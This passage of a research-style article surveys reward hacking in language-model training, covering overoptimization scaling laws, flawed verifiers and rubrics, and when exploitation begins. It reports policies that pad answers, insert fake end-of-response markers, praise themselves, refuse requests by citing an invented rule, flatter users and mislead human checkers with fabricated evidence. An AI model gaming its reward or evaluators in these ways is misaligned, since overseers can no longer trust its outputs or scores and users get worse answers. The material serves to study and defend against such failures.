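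The proxy reward keeps climbing after true quality peaks, roughly in proportion to d, so a developer who watches only the proxy reward gets no warning of the decline. Gao and colleagues also found no formula that described the proxy reward well, even though it is the quantity developers can observe.

### What moves the peak

Larger reward models gave higher peaks. In the reinforcement learning runs, α stayed nearly constant as the reward model grew, so the early gains were similar, while β shrank smoothly, which delayed the downturn. The height of the peak was predictable from the reward model's parameter count. These experiments used no KL penalty, which in this setup had only acted like early stopping.

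More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Repeating the same comparisons helped much less than adding new ones. The loss on held-out pairs, which is 0.693 for guessing, was 0.686 after one pass over 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four passes. One pass over 8,000 distinct comparisons reduced it to 0.655 and gave a substantially better gold reward.

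There was weak evidence that two proxies with the same held-out loss withstand optimization equally well, whether the loss is due to model size or to data. This may be true of proxies with the same design and source of labels, but the WorldPM run showed that it isn't true of every reward model.

The size of the policy mattered little, although a larger policy might have been expected to find the reward model's flaws sooner. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and had less to gain, but gold reward peaked for both at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also nearly the same. Only two sizes were tested, so this is weak evidence for a general rule, and Gao and colleagues warn that a policy able to manipulate its reward model deliberately could break the pattern.

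The same rise and fall occurs with other models and another training algorithm. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used the language model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and trained policies with GRPO. They fine-tuned smaller judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to predict the gold judge's scores from 0 to 9 without written reasoning. Most policies eventually got the top score of 9 from the judge they were trained against. Larger judges generally delayed the decline in the gold score and raised its peak, but every run ended in severe reward hacking. Other researchers have found the same pattern in methods that use no separate reward model.

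### Why the highest score is partly an error

Even errors that are pure chance reduce what a policy gains from a score. Suppose an answer's proxy score s is its true quality X plus an error Z, where X and Z are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. Among answers with score s, the average quality is

E[X | X + Z = s] = s · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

If quality and error vary equally, answers that score 4 have an average quality of only 2. Picking the top score selects both for good answers and for answers the reward model happened to overrate. Statisticians call the resulting shortfall the winner's curse. But average quality still rises with the score, however far the selection goes. Gao and colleagues proved this relationship and concluded that independent noise of this kind couldn't fully explain why their gold reward fell.

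A simple correlation between error and quality doesn't produce the curve either. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, analyze the case in which the two are jointly normal with covariance c. The fraction becomes

(Var(X) + c) / (Var(X) + Var(Z) + 2c).

Average quality can rise and then fall only if the relation between score and quality shifts as optimization changes the policy. If each one-point increase in score changed average quality by the same amount, quality plotted against score would be a straight line, which can't have a peak partway along.

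Even a rare exploit is enough to make true quality fall as the score is optimized. For example, one answer in a thousand might be padded nonsense with a quality of −2 that the reward model scores above every ordinary answer. For all other answers, quality and the reward model's error are independent, and each has a standard deviation of 1. The table shows the average quality of the answer that best-of-n sampling picks under these assumptions.

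| Samples | No errors | Independent errors | Independent errors and a rare exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 1.41 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | −0.42 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.72 | −2.00 |

The nonsense appears in about 1% of cases with ten samples and 63% with a thousand, and it is selected whenever it appears. The exploit would be very hard to notice in testing, because only about two in a thousand random pairs contain such an answer. Reinforcement learning can reach the exploit faster than sampling, because it makes high-scoring answers more common in the next batch.

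A learned preference for length works the same way over a continuous range, once answers grow past the point where extra words help. Gao and colleagues give this example, and saw optimized policies write very long answers when short ones would have been preferable. They attribute β mainly to such failures outside the training data, and the shortfall in α to ordinary noise. This would mean that β shrinks in larger reward models because they generalize better, though the experiment didn't test that explanation separately.

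Independent errors normally only slow the gain in quality, but they can erase it if they are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are rare but far more common than under a normal distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the error's tail is heavy enough compared with that of quality, selecting for ever higher scores brings average quality back to where it started. A huge score then almost always means a huge error, and answers with such scores have the same average quality as random ones. This mechanism can't push quality below the starting level.

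For optimization to lower true quality, the errors in the score have to favor bad answers. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the problem, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed a case of the strong form by making large, heavy-tailed errors more likely for low-quality answers. In their example, selecting for high scores drives quality to its minimum.

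Experiments can partly settle which of these describes real reward models. Kwa and colleagues sampled 16,000 texts from a chat model and scored them with Starling 7B, an open reward model. The scores were close to normally distributed, which suggests but doesn't prove that the errors also have light tails. They conclude that the fall in true quality Gao and colleagues measured probably came from a dependence between error and quality, though they acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier tails than the open ones.

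*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists three possible outcomes besides a rise followed by a fall: true quality may improve throughout, decline from the first step, or decline and then recover.

### How much improvement the data can support

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the policy may use, the achievable gain grows as

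√min(log M, K).

Whichever of the two is smaller sets the limit. The formula comes from a simplified model with a large pool of possible responses, whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The starting policy chooses without any knowledge of the rewards. Under these assumptions, no policy can gain more than

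σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The proof sets two upper bounds, one of which comes from the KL divergence. Under the starting policy, the reward of the chosen response has a normal distribution, and a standard inequality shows that moving K nats away from that policy can raise the average reward by at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t. This bound is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

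The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons give the policy no information about any other response to the prompt, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. At best, the policy picks the highest-quality response among the relevant ones. The highest of N draws from a normal distribution exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log N) on average, and setting N ≈ 2pM gives the limit.

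Aouad and colleagues also showed that a policy can come close to the limit. Comparing every pair among roughly √(2M) responses gives their full ranking, and a policy that uses this ranking achieves a gain of the same order as the limit. Random label errors don't change the order of growth. The limit levels off and never falls, because it describes the best use of the data. The decline that Gao and colleagues observed occurs when a policy keeps optimizing an imperfect proxy beyond what the data support.

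A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold scores, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The researchers took 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations and built 300 pairs of responses for each. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, adding all 300 pairs for a prompt at once. They then used 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses each, to find the number of samples at which best-of-n selection gave the highest gold reward.

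For the smallest proxy, the curve a + b√(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a curve in √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. But log M without the square root did almost as well, at 99.0%, and slightly better when the labels were noisy, at 95.4% against 95.1%. The difference between the two logarithmic forms was statistically significant only for the two larger proxies trained on clean labels. The evidence is therefore strong that returns diminish roughly logarithmically, but weaker that the square root belongs in the formula. The researchers did not train any policy with reinforcement learning; their second method only reweighted the sampled responses to imitate the ideal result of such training.

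If the law holds, raising the peak even slightly by adding data takes many more comparisons. Where data is the limit, doubling the gain means quadrupling log M, which raises M to the fourth power, so a developer with 1,000 comparisons would need a trillion. A gain 10% larger than the one from 300,000 comparisons would take about 4.2 million, or 14 times as many. These figures leave out the constants in the law, and the fitted curves include an added constant that would change the exact exponent.

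By the same reasoning, the KL budget should grow with log M, so ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats of optimization. In best-of-n sampling, that means ten times as many samples.

### Where gold models differ from people

Unlike people, a gold model gives the same answer every time, and *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) found that this consistency can affect whether the measured win rate eventually falls. When crowdworkers supplied the preferences and judged the results, the policies' win rate rose and then fell as optimization continued. When GPT-4 with a single prompt replaced the crowdworkers, the win rate no longer fell, even though GPT-4 agreed with the majority of human labelers about as often as another human did (65% against 66%). The fall returned when the simulation used 13 differently configured labelers and flipped a quarter of the labels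 at random. Dubois and colleagues suspect that inconsistent labels produce a worse reward model, which the policy can exploit sooner. A gold model that labels without noise may therefore overstate how much optimization is safe.

Gold models also score some answers oddly. Gao and colleagues show the answers that best-of-n sampling selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, the selected answer was a sponge, which had a gold score of 0.48. With 30,000 samples, it was a rambling answer about potholes, which scored higher, at 0.55.

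The deeper limitation is that the labels themselves may not match what people want. Gao and colleagues say the main gap in their study is that a human labeler can choose an answer that only appears to be right, whereas their gold model defines the truth and so cannot make this mistake. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured this kind of error on tasks with known answers. People had 3 minutes to check an answer about a long text, or 10 minutes to check a program. After RLHF, they approved the policy's output more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points, so a curve of human approval would have shown steady progress even though correctness barely improved. On questions about a text, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one of the reward models.

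A policy can exploit a gold model in the same way. When Liu, Yu and colleagues trained policies against judges that reason in writing before they score, the gold score kept rising throughout training. But one such policy, built on an 8-billion-parameter model, was producing refusals. Its outputs declined the request, cited an invented rule that prohibited it, and added a note praising the refusal. The gold judge gave these outputs high scores even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to catch the trick.

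Using several gold models makes a study less dependent on the quirks of any one. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) averaged the verdicts of three leading models from different companies. Two human experts checked 50 verdicts from one of these models and found no errors. The researchers still caution that the three models may share biases, which could matter more as a policy's output changes during training.

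## Why tasks without a checkable answer are hit harder

Reward hacking also occurs on tasks with checkable answers, but it is worse without an answer key. A response that exploits a weakness in the reward model can outscore every honest answer, and the score doesn't show when quality begins to fall. Tests of the reward model before the policy is trained often miss the weakness. The people or models that evaluate the trained policy may then make the same mistake as the reward model.

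### How much a trick can earn

Suppose a policy initially answers a prompt correctly in 30% of its attempts. Another 69.9% are plainly wrong, and 0.1% are wrong in a way that exploits a weakness in the scoring. The ideal policy multiplies each response's original probability by exp(r/β). The table shows the result when β is 0.1, plainly wrong answers get a reward of 0 and correct answers get a reward of 1.

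| Scoring | Reward for the exploit | Correct answers after training | Exploits after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound answer check | 0 | 99.99% | almost none |
| Flawed answer check | 1 | 99.7% | 0.3% |
| Learned score that overrates the exploit | 2 | 1.3% | 98.7% |

The flawed check gives the exploit the same reward as a correct answer but never a higher one, so the policy's ratio stays at one exploit for every 300 correct answers. A learned score can rate the exploit higher, and a difference of even one point is enough for the policy to end up producing mostly exploits.

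Real training falls short of this ideal, and a flawed check can have worse effects. If the policy never answers a prompt correctly, only the exploit earns any reward, and by the same formula it makes up 96% of the output.

An answer check also stops producing updates once the policy always passes it. When every response in a GRPO group earns a reward of 1, all the advantages are zero and the group has no effect on the policy. A learned preference model rarely gives every response exactly the same score, so the updates continue.

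*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) compares exact and flawed rewards on the same task. A policy with 4 billion parameters had to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked an action, citing the features of the request that decided the outcome. The researchers could compute exactly which features those were, so they could measure the true accuracy of every explanation, whatever reward the policy was training on.

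Training on the exact reward raised accuracy from 0.731 to an average of 0.871 on access-control programs that the policy had not seen. One flawed reward checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision. It did not penalize extra features, so the policy learned to pad its explanations with them. One explanation from late in training cited eight features when only three mattered. The flawed reward reached 0.940 while true accuracy fell to 0.667.

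Another reward checked only whether the explanation named the right decision (allow or block). The policy already did this reliably, so 137 of the 150 training steps gave it nothing to learn from, and accuracy fell slightly to 0.714.

The experiment also suggests that a program is not always a safer reward than a learned judge. The reward that did the damage was a program, while a version that used a language model to read the explanations did no harm. The language model only identified the cited features, and a program still compared them with the true ones. The first reward did damage because it missed a fault that the policy could easily produce. Further runs with other models and settings confirmed the direction of the effect but not its size.

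A reward for open-ended quality is more exposed to this problem because nobody can list in advance everything it overlooks.

### The score does not show when to stop

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program or model called a verifier decides whether each response earns the reward. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that even a complete record of training does not help developers detect wrong answers that the verifier accepted, and may not be enough to determine the policy's true rate of correct answers. If an accepted wrong answer and a correct answer both earn 1, developers can't tell them apart by their rewards.

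The proposed remedy is to audit some of the responses and use the resulting correctness labels to adjust training. An auditor can produce such labels for a mathematics problem but can only add another opinion about a letter of condolence.

Rubrics are an attempt to get closer to a checkable answer by splitting quality into many small yes-or-no questions. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how well this holds up under training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on medical and scientific questions, each with its own list of weighted criteria. A language model acted as the verifier and marked each criterion as met or not met. The reward was

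reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria.

The researchers compared a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, with a strong one, gpt-oss-120b. Before training, they measured how often each agreed with the majority of a panel of three leading models from different companies. They did not use the panel in training. The weak verifier agreed with the panel on 83% of the medical criteria and 76% of the scientific ones, and the strong verifier agreed on 92% of both.

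Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues identified the criteria for which the policy had newly earned credit. They calculated the share of that credit, by weight, that all three panel models rejected.

| | Weak verifier | Strong verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | rose from 39% to 65% | stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Scientific questions | rose from 63% to 75% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

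Late in the medical run with the weak verifier, the policy was mostly learning to get undeserved credit. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise of about 25 percentage points on the medical questions.

The training reward did not reveal this, because it peaked at or just before the end of all four runs, while the panel's reward under the weak verifier peaked around the middle. Results on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with physician-written rubrics, confirmed the decline. The score in the weak-verifier run rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 but had fallen to 0.277 by step 450. Under the strong verifier, it reached 0.316.

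The weak verifier made about seven times as many mistakes as the stronger one, but both made the same kinds in similar proportions. They gave full credit to answers that met only one of two required conditions, only implied a required claim, or mentioned a related concept instead of the right one.

Mahmoud and colleagues did find a way to sometimes detect the panel's peak without outside judges, though not from the training reward. They sampled answers with the rubric in the policy's prompt, then compared how probable the policy found those answers with and without the rubric. The two probabilities move closer together as the policy learns to meet the criteria unprompted, and in every run they were closest within 100 training steps of the peak. However, this measure only tracks progress toward the rubric, so it can't show whether the rubric itself is incomplete.

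### When the rubric itself is the weakness

An incomplete rubric was a serious problem even with the strong verifier. The panel compared answers from the trained medical policy with answers from the original model. It preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when judging by the rubric, but the same models preferred the original on 78.4% when judging overall quality without the rubric.

The judges without the rubric also rated the answers on a scale from 1 to 7.

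| | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the policy followed the rubrics' incentives. Criteria that reward an answer for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that penalize errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. Listing the facts a good answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways an answer can be misleading or bloated. The policy's answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters on average and contained more false claims. Length growth can therefore return even when no reward model has learned to prefer long answers, because each added claim is another chance to meet a criterion.

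The size of the decline is less certain than its direction. The judge models working without a rubric were instructed to count false claims and to rank a short, accurate answer above a long list with several errors. This is reasonable for medicine, but it also primes the judges against the kind of answer the policy had learned to write. On HealthBench prompts, where the rubrics put more weight on errors, overall quality fell only from 4.64 to 4.41. The researchers also ran each configuration only once.

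### Accuracy tests miss the weakness

Developers who choose a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs can pick the wrong one, as the WorldPM run showed. Zhang and colleagues also tested their reward models on replies from an unfamiliar language model. WorldPM again beat the team's own generative judge, by 78% to 69%, although the judge later produced stable training. The judge's test was harder, because it had to choose correctly whichever reply came first. Still, these figures did not indicate that WorldPM would be so much easier to exploit.

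The same team's second reward was for sounding human. The team first used existing language models as judges, but the policy learned to write strange text that these judges scored highly. The team saved these outputs as difficult test cases and trained two judges of its own. One judge saw only the reply, and the other also saw the conversation before it.

| Judge | Accuracy on ordinary test | Accuracy on earlier exploits | Result in training |
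|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the reply only | 90.8% | 90.6% | severe reward hacking |
| Sees the conversation too | 89.5% | 31.3% | usable |

The judge that caught nine in ten of the earlier exploits was the worse one to train on. It couldn't detect whether a reply made sense in context, so the policy learned to produce replies that sounded natural but ignored the logic of the conversation. Old exploits show the weaknesses of a previous judge, but a new judge can have a different weakness, and training will push the policy to exploit it.

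Liu, Yu and colleagues found the same disconnect in a more controlled setting. Their smaller judges learned from about 164,000 responses that the gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, had scored. Some of these judges gave a score directly. Others first reasoned in writing, and most of these learned by copying the gold judge's own reasoning. A second stage of training then rewarded them for matching its scores:

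reward = 1 − (predicted score − gold score)² / 81,

where 81 is the largest possible squared error on a scale from 0 to 9.

The researchers measured how well each judge agreed with the gold judge on held-out responses, using a statistic that is 100 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. They then trained policies against each judge.

| Judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold score late in training |
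|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | declined |
| 14 billion, no reasoning, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.7 | declined |
| 8 billion, reasoning, without copying the gold judge | 86.0 | declined |
| 4 billion, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 85.9 | kept rising |
| 8 billion, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 89.3 | kept rising |

The judge with the highest agreement in this table led to reward hacking, while the gold score kept rising under the judge with the lowest agreement. Both outcomes occurred at an agreement of about 86. The held-out responses came from the same mixture as the training data, as in the earlier tests of length preferences.

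Longer reasoning by the judge reduced reward hacking. A judge with 8 billion parameters that wrote an average of 43 tokens of reasoning allowed worse reward hacking than one that wrote 200, and the best results came with nearly 1,000. The judge's size also mattered, since policies trained against a reasoning judge with 1.7 billion parameters still declined. With the largest of the judges that gave scores directly, adding a KL penalty of any strength did not prevent reward hacking.

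### Outside judges fall for the same tricks

The high gold scores were misleading in at least one case, the policy described earlier that refused requests and praised its own refusals. Liu and colleagues had trained it from Llama-3.1-8B against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. Its gold score improved slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply, probably because the policy had learned this strategy. It also inserted a false end-of-response marker before the praise, so that the praise might pass for someone else's assessment. The researchers read more than 100 of its outputs and found this strategy throughout.

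The gold judge's weakness is perhaps unsurprising, because the smaller judge was trained on its reasoning and could have acquired the same flaws. The team therefore also tested their policies on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark on which a different model, GPT-4.1, compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. One part of the benchmark covers creative writing, and the other has hard prompts on subjects such as software engineering and mathematics. The tested policies included a second Llama policy, trained against a reasoning judge that compared responses in pairs.

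| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama policy, judge comparing pairs | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama policy, judge giving scores | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |

A small model that mostly wrote deceptive text thus almost matched o3, a leading reasoning model of 2025. Without the benchmark's usual adjustment for style, the policy trained on pairs scored 99.2% and 97.2%, ahead of every other model on the list.

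This policy did try to answer, but it surrounded its answers with false end-of-text markers and repeated praise. It also added requirements that the user had never stated and that its own answer met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as genuine and penalize the competing answer for missing them.

Many of the hard prompts have answers that someone could check by running code or doing a calculation. The benchmark used a language model as the judge instead, and the deception worked on these prompts too. A checkable answer offers no protection unless something checks it.

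The deception was less effective for policies trained from two Qwen models, which scored lower on the benchmark. Liu and colleagues suspect that the starting models explain the difference. Still, one success shows that a separate judge, new prompts and a different scoring format don't guarantee an independent evaluation.

### People can be misled too

Wen and colleagues showed in 2024 that RLHF can make human evaluators' judgments worse, which makes people a less reliable substitute for a checkable answer. The researchers also trained policies on the true answers instead of imperfect rewards. Correctness then improved, and the policies misled people far less often when they were wrong. This supports the view that the imperfect reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

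The effect also appeared with a reward model built from public votes between chatbots. Evaluators accepted 47% of wrong answers about a text before the language model was trained on it, and 70% afterward. For incorrect programs, the share rose from 30% to 48%. The evaluators weren't working less hard, since they used the full three minutes on the texts both before and after RLHF and spent slightly longer on the programs afterward.

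On the texts, the trained policies supported wrong answers with more convincing fabricated evidence, including invented statistics, and argued more consistently. The starting models also fabricated evidence, but it was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. On the programming task, the trained policy wrote code that was harder to read, and its wrong programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

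Wen and colleagues note that developers who check a few outputs by hand can be misled in the same way. Their experiments used models with 7 billion parameters and evaluators under time pressure, so they don't show how well experts with unlimited time would do. But people rarely have unlimited time when their preferences are collected at large scale.

A similar failure occurred in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on April 25 and began to withdraw it three days later. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

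OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the sycophancy partly to a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favor agreeable responses. The company believes this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The standard tests did not catch the sycophancy, and none of OpenAI's release tests specifically measured it. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update based on the users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision.

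The trial with users was a weak safeguard because it relied partly on the same kind of approval that the new reward measured. If users enjoy flattery, flattery raises both the reward and the trial's result. OpenAI changed several things at once and published no measurements that separate their effects, so the episode doesn't prove that the ratings alone caused the sycophancy. It also doesn't show a gold reward that rose and then fell.

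### Verifiable rewards can be exploited too

One objection to this argument is that policies also exploit answer checks. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied tasks in which a model must infer a general rule from examples, for example that trains carrying red cars go east. Some models instead listed the direction of each train. The verifier accepted this because it checked only whether the output labeled each example correctly. The shortcut appeared in models trained with verifiable rewards, including GPT-5 and Olmo3, but not in models without that training, such as GPT-4o.

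Wen and colleagues' programming reward was also a check a computer could run. To imitate how people check code, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for a problem. A wrong program can pass an incomplete set of tests, just as a padded answer can get a high score from a reward model.

*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two competing accounts of how serious verifier errors are. According to one, training tolerates a noisy verifier, and any reward hacking comes from habits the model already had. According to the other, training amplifies even rare exploits, and systematic verifier errors can delay learning, halt it or make it collapse.

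Part of the disagreement may come from differences in the kind of error. In the access-control experiment, random mistakes in reading the explanations only weakened the learning signal, whereas a reward that consistently failed to penalize padding led the policy to pad. Prompt difficulty should also matter, because a policy that often finds the right answer gains little from an exploit that earns the same reward, while a policy that never finds it can earn that reward only through an exploit.

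Learned scores can even help repair a verifiable reward. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) notes that earlier researchers responded to exploits of instruction checks by adding a preference reward model or an LLM judge. A program can confirm that a response meets a formal requirement, such as a word limit, without detecting that the response ignores the rest of the request.

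The more lasting difference is that developers can find and fix the faults in a program. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) applies fuzzing, a standard way of testing software with large numbers of unusual inputs, to the verifier before training begins. It looks for defects such as a code checker that runs only the visible tests or accepts printed text as proof that a program works. Developers can then correct the checker and test it again.

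Developers may not recognize a defect in a learned score, because a high score for an odd story could be an error or a sound judgment. One solution is to plant the defect deliberately, as *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does with known biases in an LLM judge.

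## When exploitation starts and what sets the time

Planting a known defect also helps researchers tell when reward hacking begins, because they know what to look for. This onset is the training step, sample count or KL distance at which the hacking becomes measurable, so it depends on the measurement as well as the policy.

### How researchers date the onset

The simplest way to detect reward hacking is to look at the training curves. Zhang and colleagues recognized it in the WorldPM run from a sudden jump in reward and length. But a jump in length isn't always reward hacking. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a report on an Nvidia language model, describes responses that quickly grew longer during training against a judge. Most of the growth was in the model's reasoning, and the judge received only the final answer, so the extra reasoning could not have influenced the score directly.

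Another method is to find the training step at which the gold reward peaks. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories, using judges that picked the better of two attempts. A larger model, trained on Reddit votes, supplied the gold ratings. With a judge that reasoned in writing before choosing, the gold rating peaked near step 130 for a policy with 8 billion parameters and near step 320 for one with 4 billion. For two smaller policies, it peaked near the end of the roughly 460 recorded steps. Gao and colleagues had found almost no effect of policy size, but they measured the peak in KL divergence. Larger policies may reach the same KL divergence in fewer steps.

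Finding a peak requires testing often and on enough examples. *Better Call Reward* (2026) gives early results from a run on legal questions, with accuracy measured on 84 held-out examples.

| Step | KL divergence | Proxy reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.0009 | −0.350 | 50.0% |
| 30 | 0.0020 | −0.342 | 44.0% |
| 45 | 0.0073 | −0.088 | 33.3% |

Accuracy fell as the proxy reward rose, but the first drop is only five questions and could be chance. The table therefore shows only that the onset was somewhere in the first 45 steps. The KL figures are so small that they are probably averages per token. If so, the last one comes to about 3.6 nats for a 500-token response, so an onset given in nats is hard to interpret without knowing whether the KL is averaged per token or per response.

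A fixed rule makes the onset reproducible, but results still depend on the threshold chosen. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) compared smaller and larger judges from three model families. At the lower of two thresholds, onset came 19% to 25% earlier with the smaller judge in two of the families. At the higher threshold, none of the differences was statistically distinguishable from zero.

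### A judge with a known bias

CHERRL, the training environment introduced in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, dates the onset with a rule that combines two signals. The policy trains on

proxy reward = clean score + 0.5 · b,

where the clean score is an ordinary LLM judge's rating from 0 to 1. A second judge sets b to 1 if the response contains a chosen feature and to 0 otherwise. The researchers used four features: particular words, a fixed format, warm closing phrases and praise of the response itself. They planted each one separately in training on medical questions and on instruction following, which made eight runs. The policy had 4 billion parameters and trained with GRPO.

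The onset is the first step at which both of these conditions hold, after smoothing over five steps:

- The average gap between the proxy reward and the clean score reaches a threshold.
- The share of high-scoring responses that contain the feature reaches a threshold.

The researchers tried three thresholds for the gap (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) and four for the share (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%). They took the most common of the 12 resulting steps as the onset and gave the earliest and latest as a range. Each response with the feature adds 0.5 to the gap, so the gap thresholds correspond to 16% to 24% of all responses earning the bonus.

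Six of the eight runs ended in reward hacking.

| Planted preference | Task | Onset, in steps | Range | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm closing phrases | Medical | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| Particular words | Medical | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| Particular words | Instructions | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| Fixed format | Instructions | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise | Medical | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
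| Self-praise | Instructions | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

No hacking appeared when the judge favored warm closing phrases in instruction following or a fixed format in medical answers. The researchers suspect that these features are so rare in those tasks that the policy would have needed more training to find them.

The odds ratio in the last column comes from the first 60 steps, before any hacking. It is the odds that a successful response (one with a clean score above 0.5) contains the feature, divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does. A ratio of 1 means the feature is equally common in both groups. If 5% of successful responses and 9% of unsuccessful ones contained self-praise, the ratio would be about 0.53.

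Exploitation tended to start late in runs with a low ratio. The proposed explanation is that a feature common in good responses spreads as the policy learns the task, while learning the task initially works against a feature common in bad ones.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. It rests on six runs, and a further test with different bonus sizes gave mixed results. The researchers repeated the format run on instructions and the word run on medical questions with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. The format run had the later onset with all three bonuses, including the original, so under this explanation it should always have had the lower odds ratio. It did only with the original bonus. When the researchers calculated the ratio from the first 30 steps instead of 60, the format run had the higher ratio with all three bonuses.

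In the medical word run, a larger bonus brought the onset forward, from step 133 with a bonus of 0.3 to step 91 with 0.5 and step 70 with 1.0. In the format run, the share of high-scoring responses with the planted format reached 20% at about step 170 whatever the bonus. The onset still seemed to come sooner as the bonus grew, at steps 316, 301 and 262 for the same three bonuses. This apparent change may come from the rule used to identify the onset, because a larger bonus widens the reward gap even if the policy behaves the same way.

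Format hacking also spread slowly once it began, whereas in the other five runs the shortcut's frequency rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps of onset. When directly asked to use each feature, the untrained policy produced the format only 66% of the time, compared with 95% to 100% for the other features.

Self-praise was the last exploit to appear on both tasks, but it did the most harm to the skill being trained. On the HealthBench medical benchmark, the policy scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias, and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus.

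Developers have no clean score in an ordinary run, so the researchers also tested whether an AI agent could find when the hacking began from the training logs alone. The better version of the agent was off by a total of 120 steps across the six runs, 82 of them in the gradual format run. Simpler monitors that judged a few responses from each of 16 steps in isolation missed the hacking entirely in three runs.

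### Counting rewarded exploits

CHERRL's odds ratio is available only after training has started. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict beforehand which exploit a policy would adopt first. They reasoned that GRPO can reinforce an exploit only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. The expected number of rewarded exploits per step, which they call exposure, is therefore

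exposure = responses per step × share that use the exploit × share of those the judge accepts.

Suppose the policy writes 256 responses per step, 2% of them use an exploit, and the judge accepts 60% of those. The exposure is

256 × 0.02 × 0.6 ≈ 3 rewarded exploits per step.

If the exploit takes hold after about 400 rewards, it will need about 130 steps to get there if the rate of rewards stays constant. The real number should be lower, because each reward makes the exploit more common. If the rate averages twice its starting value, 65 steps are enough.

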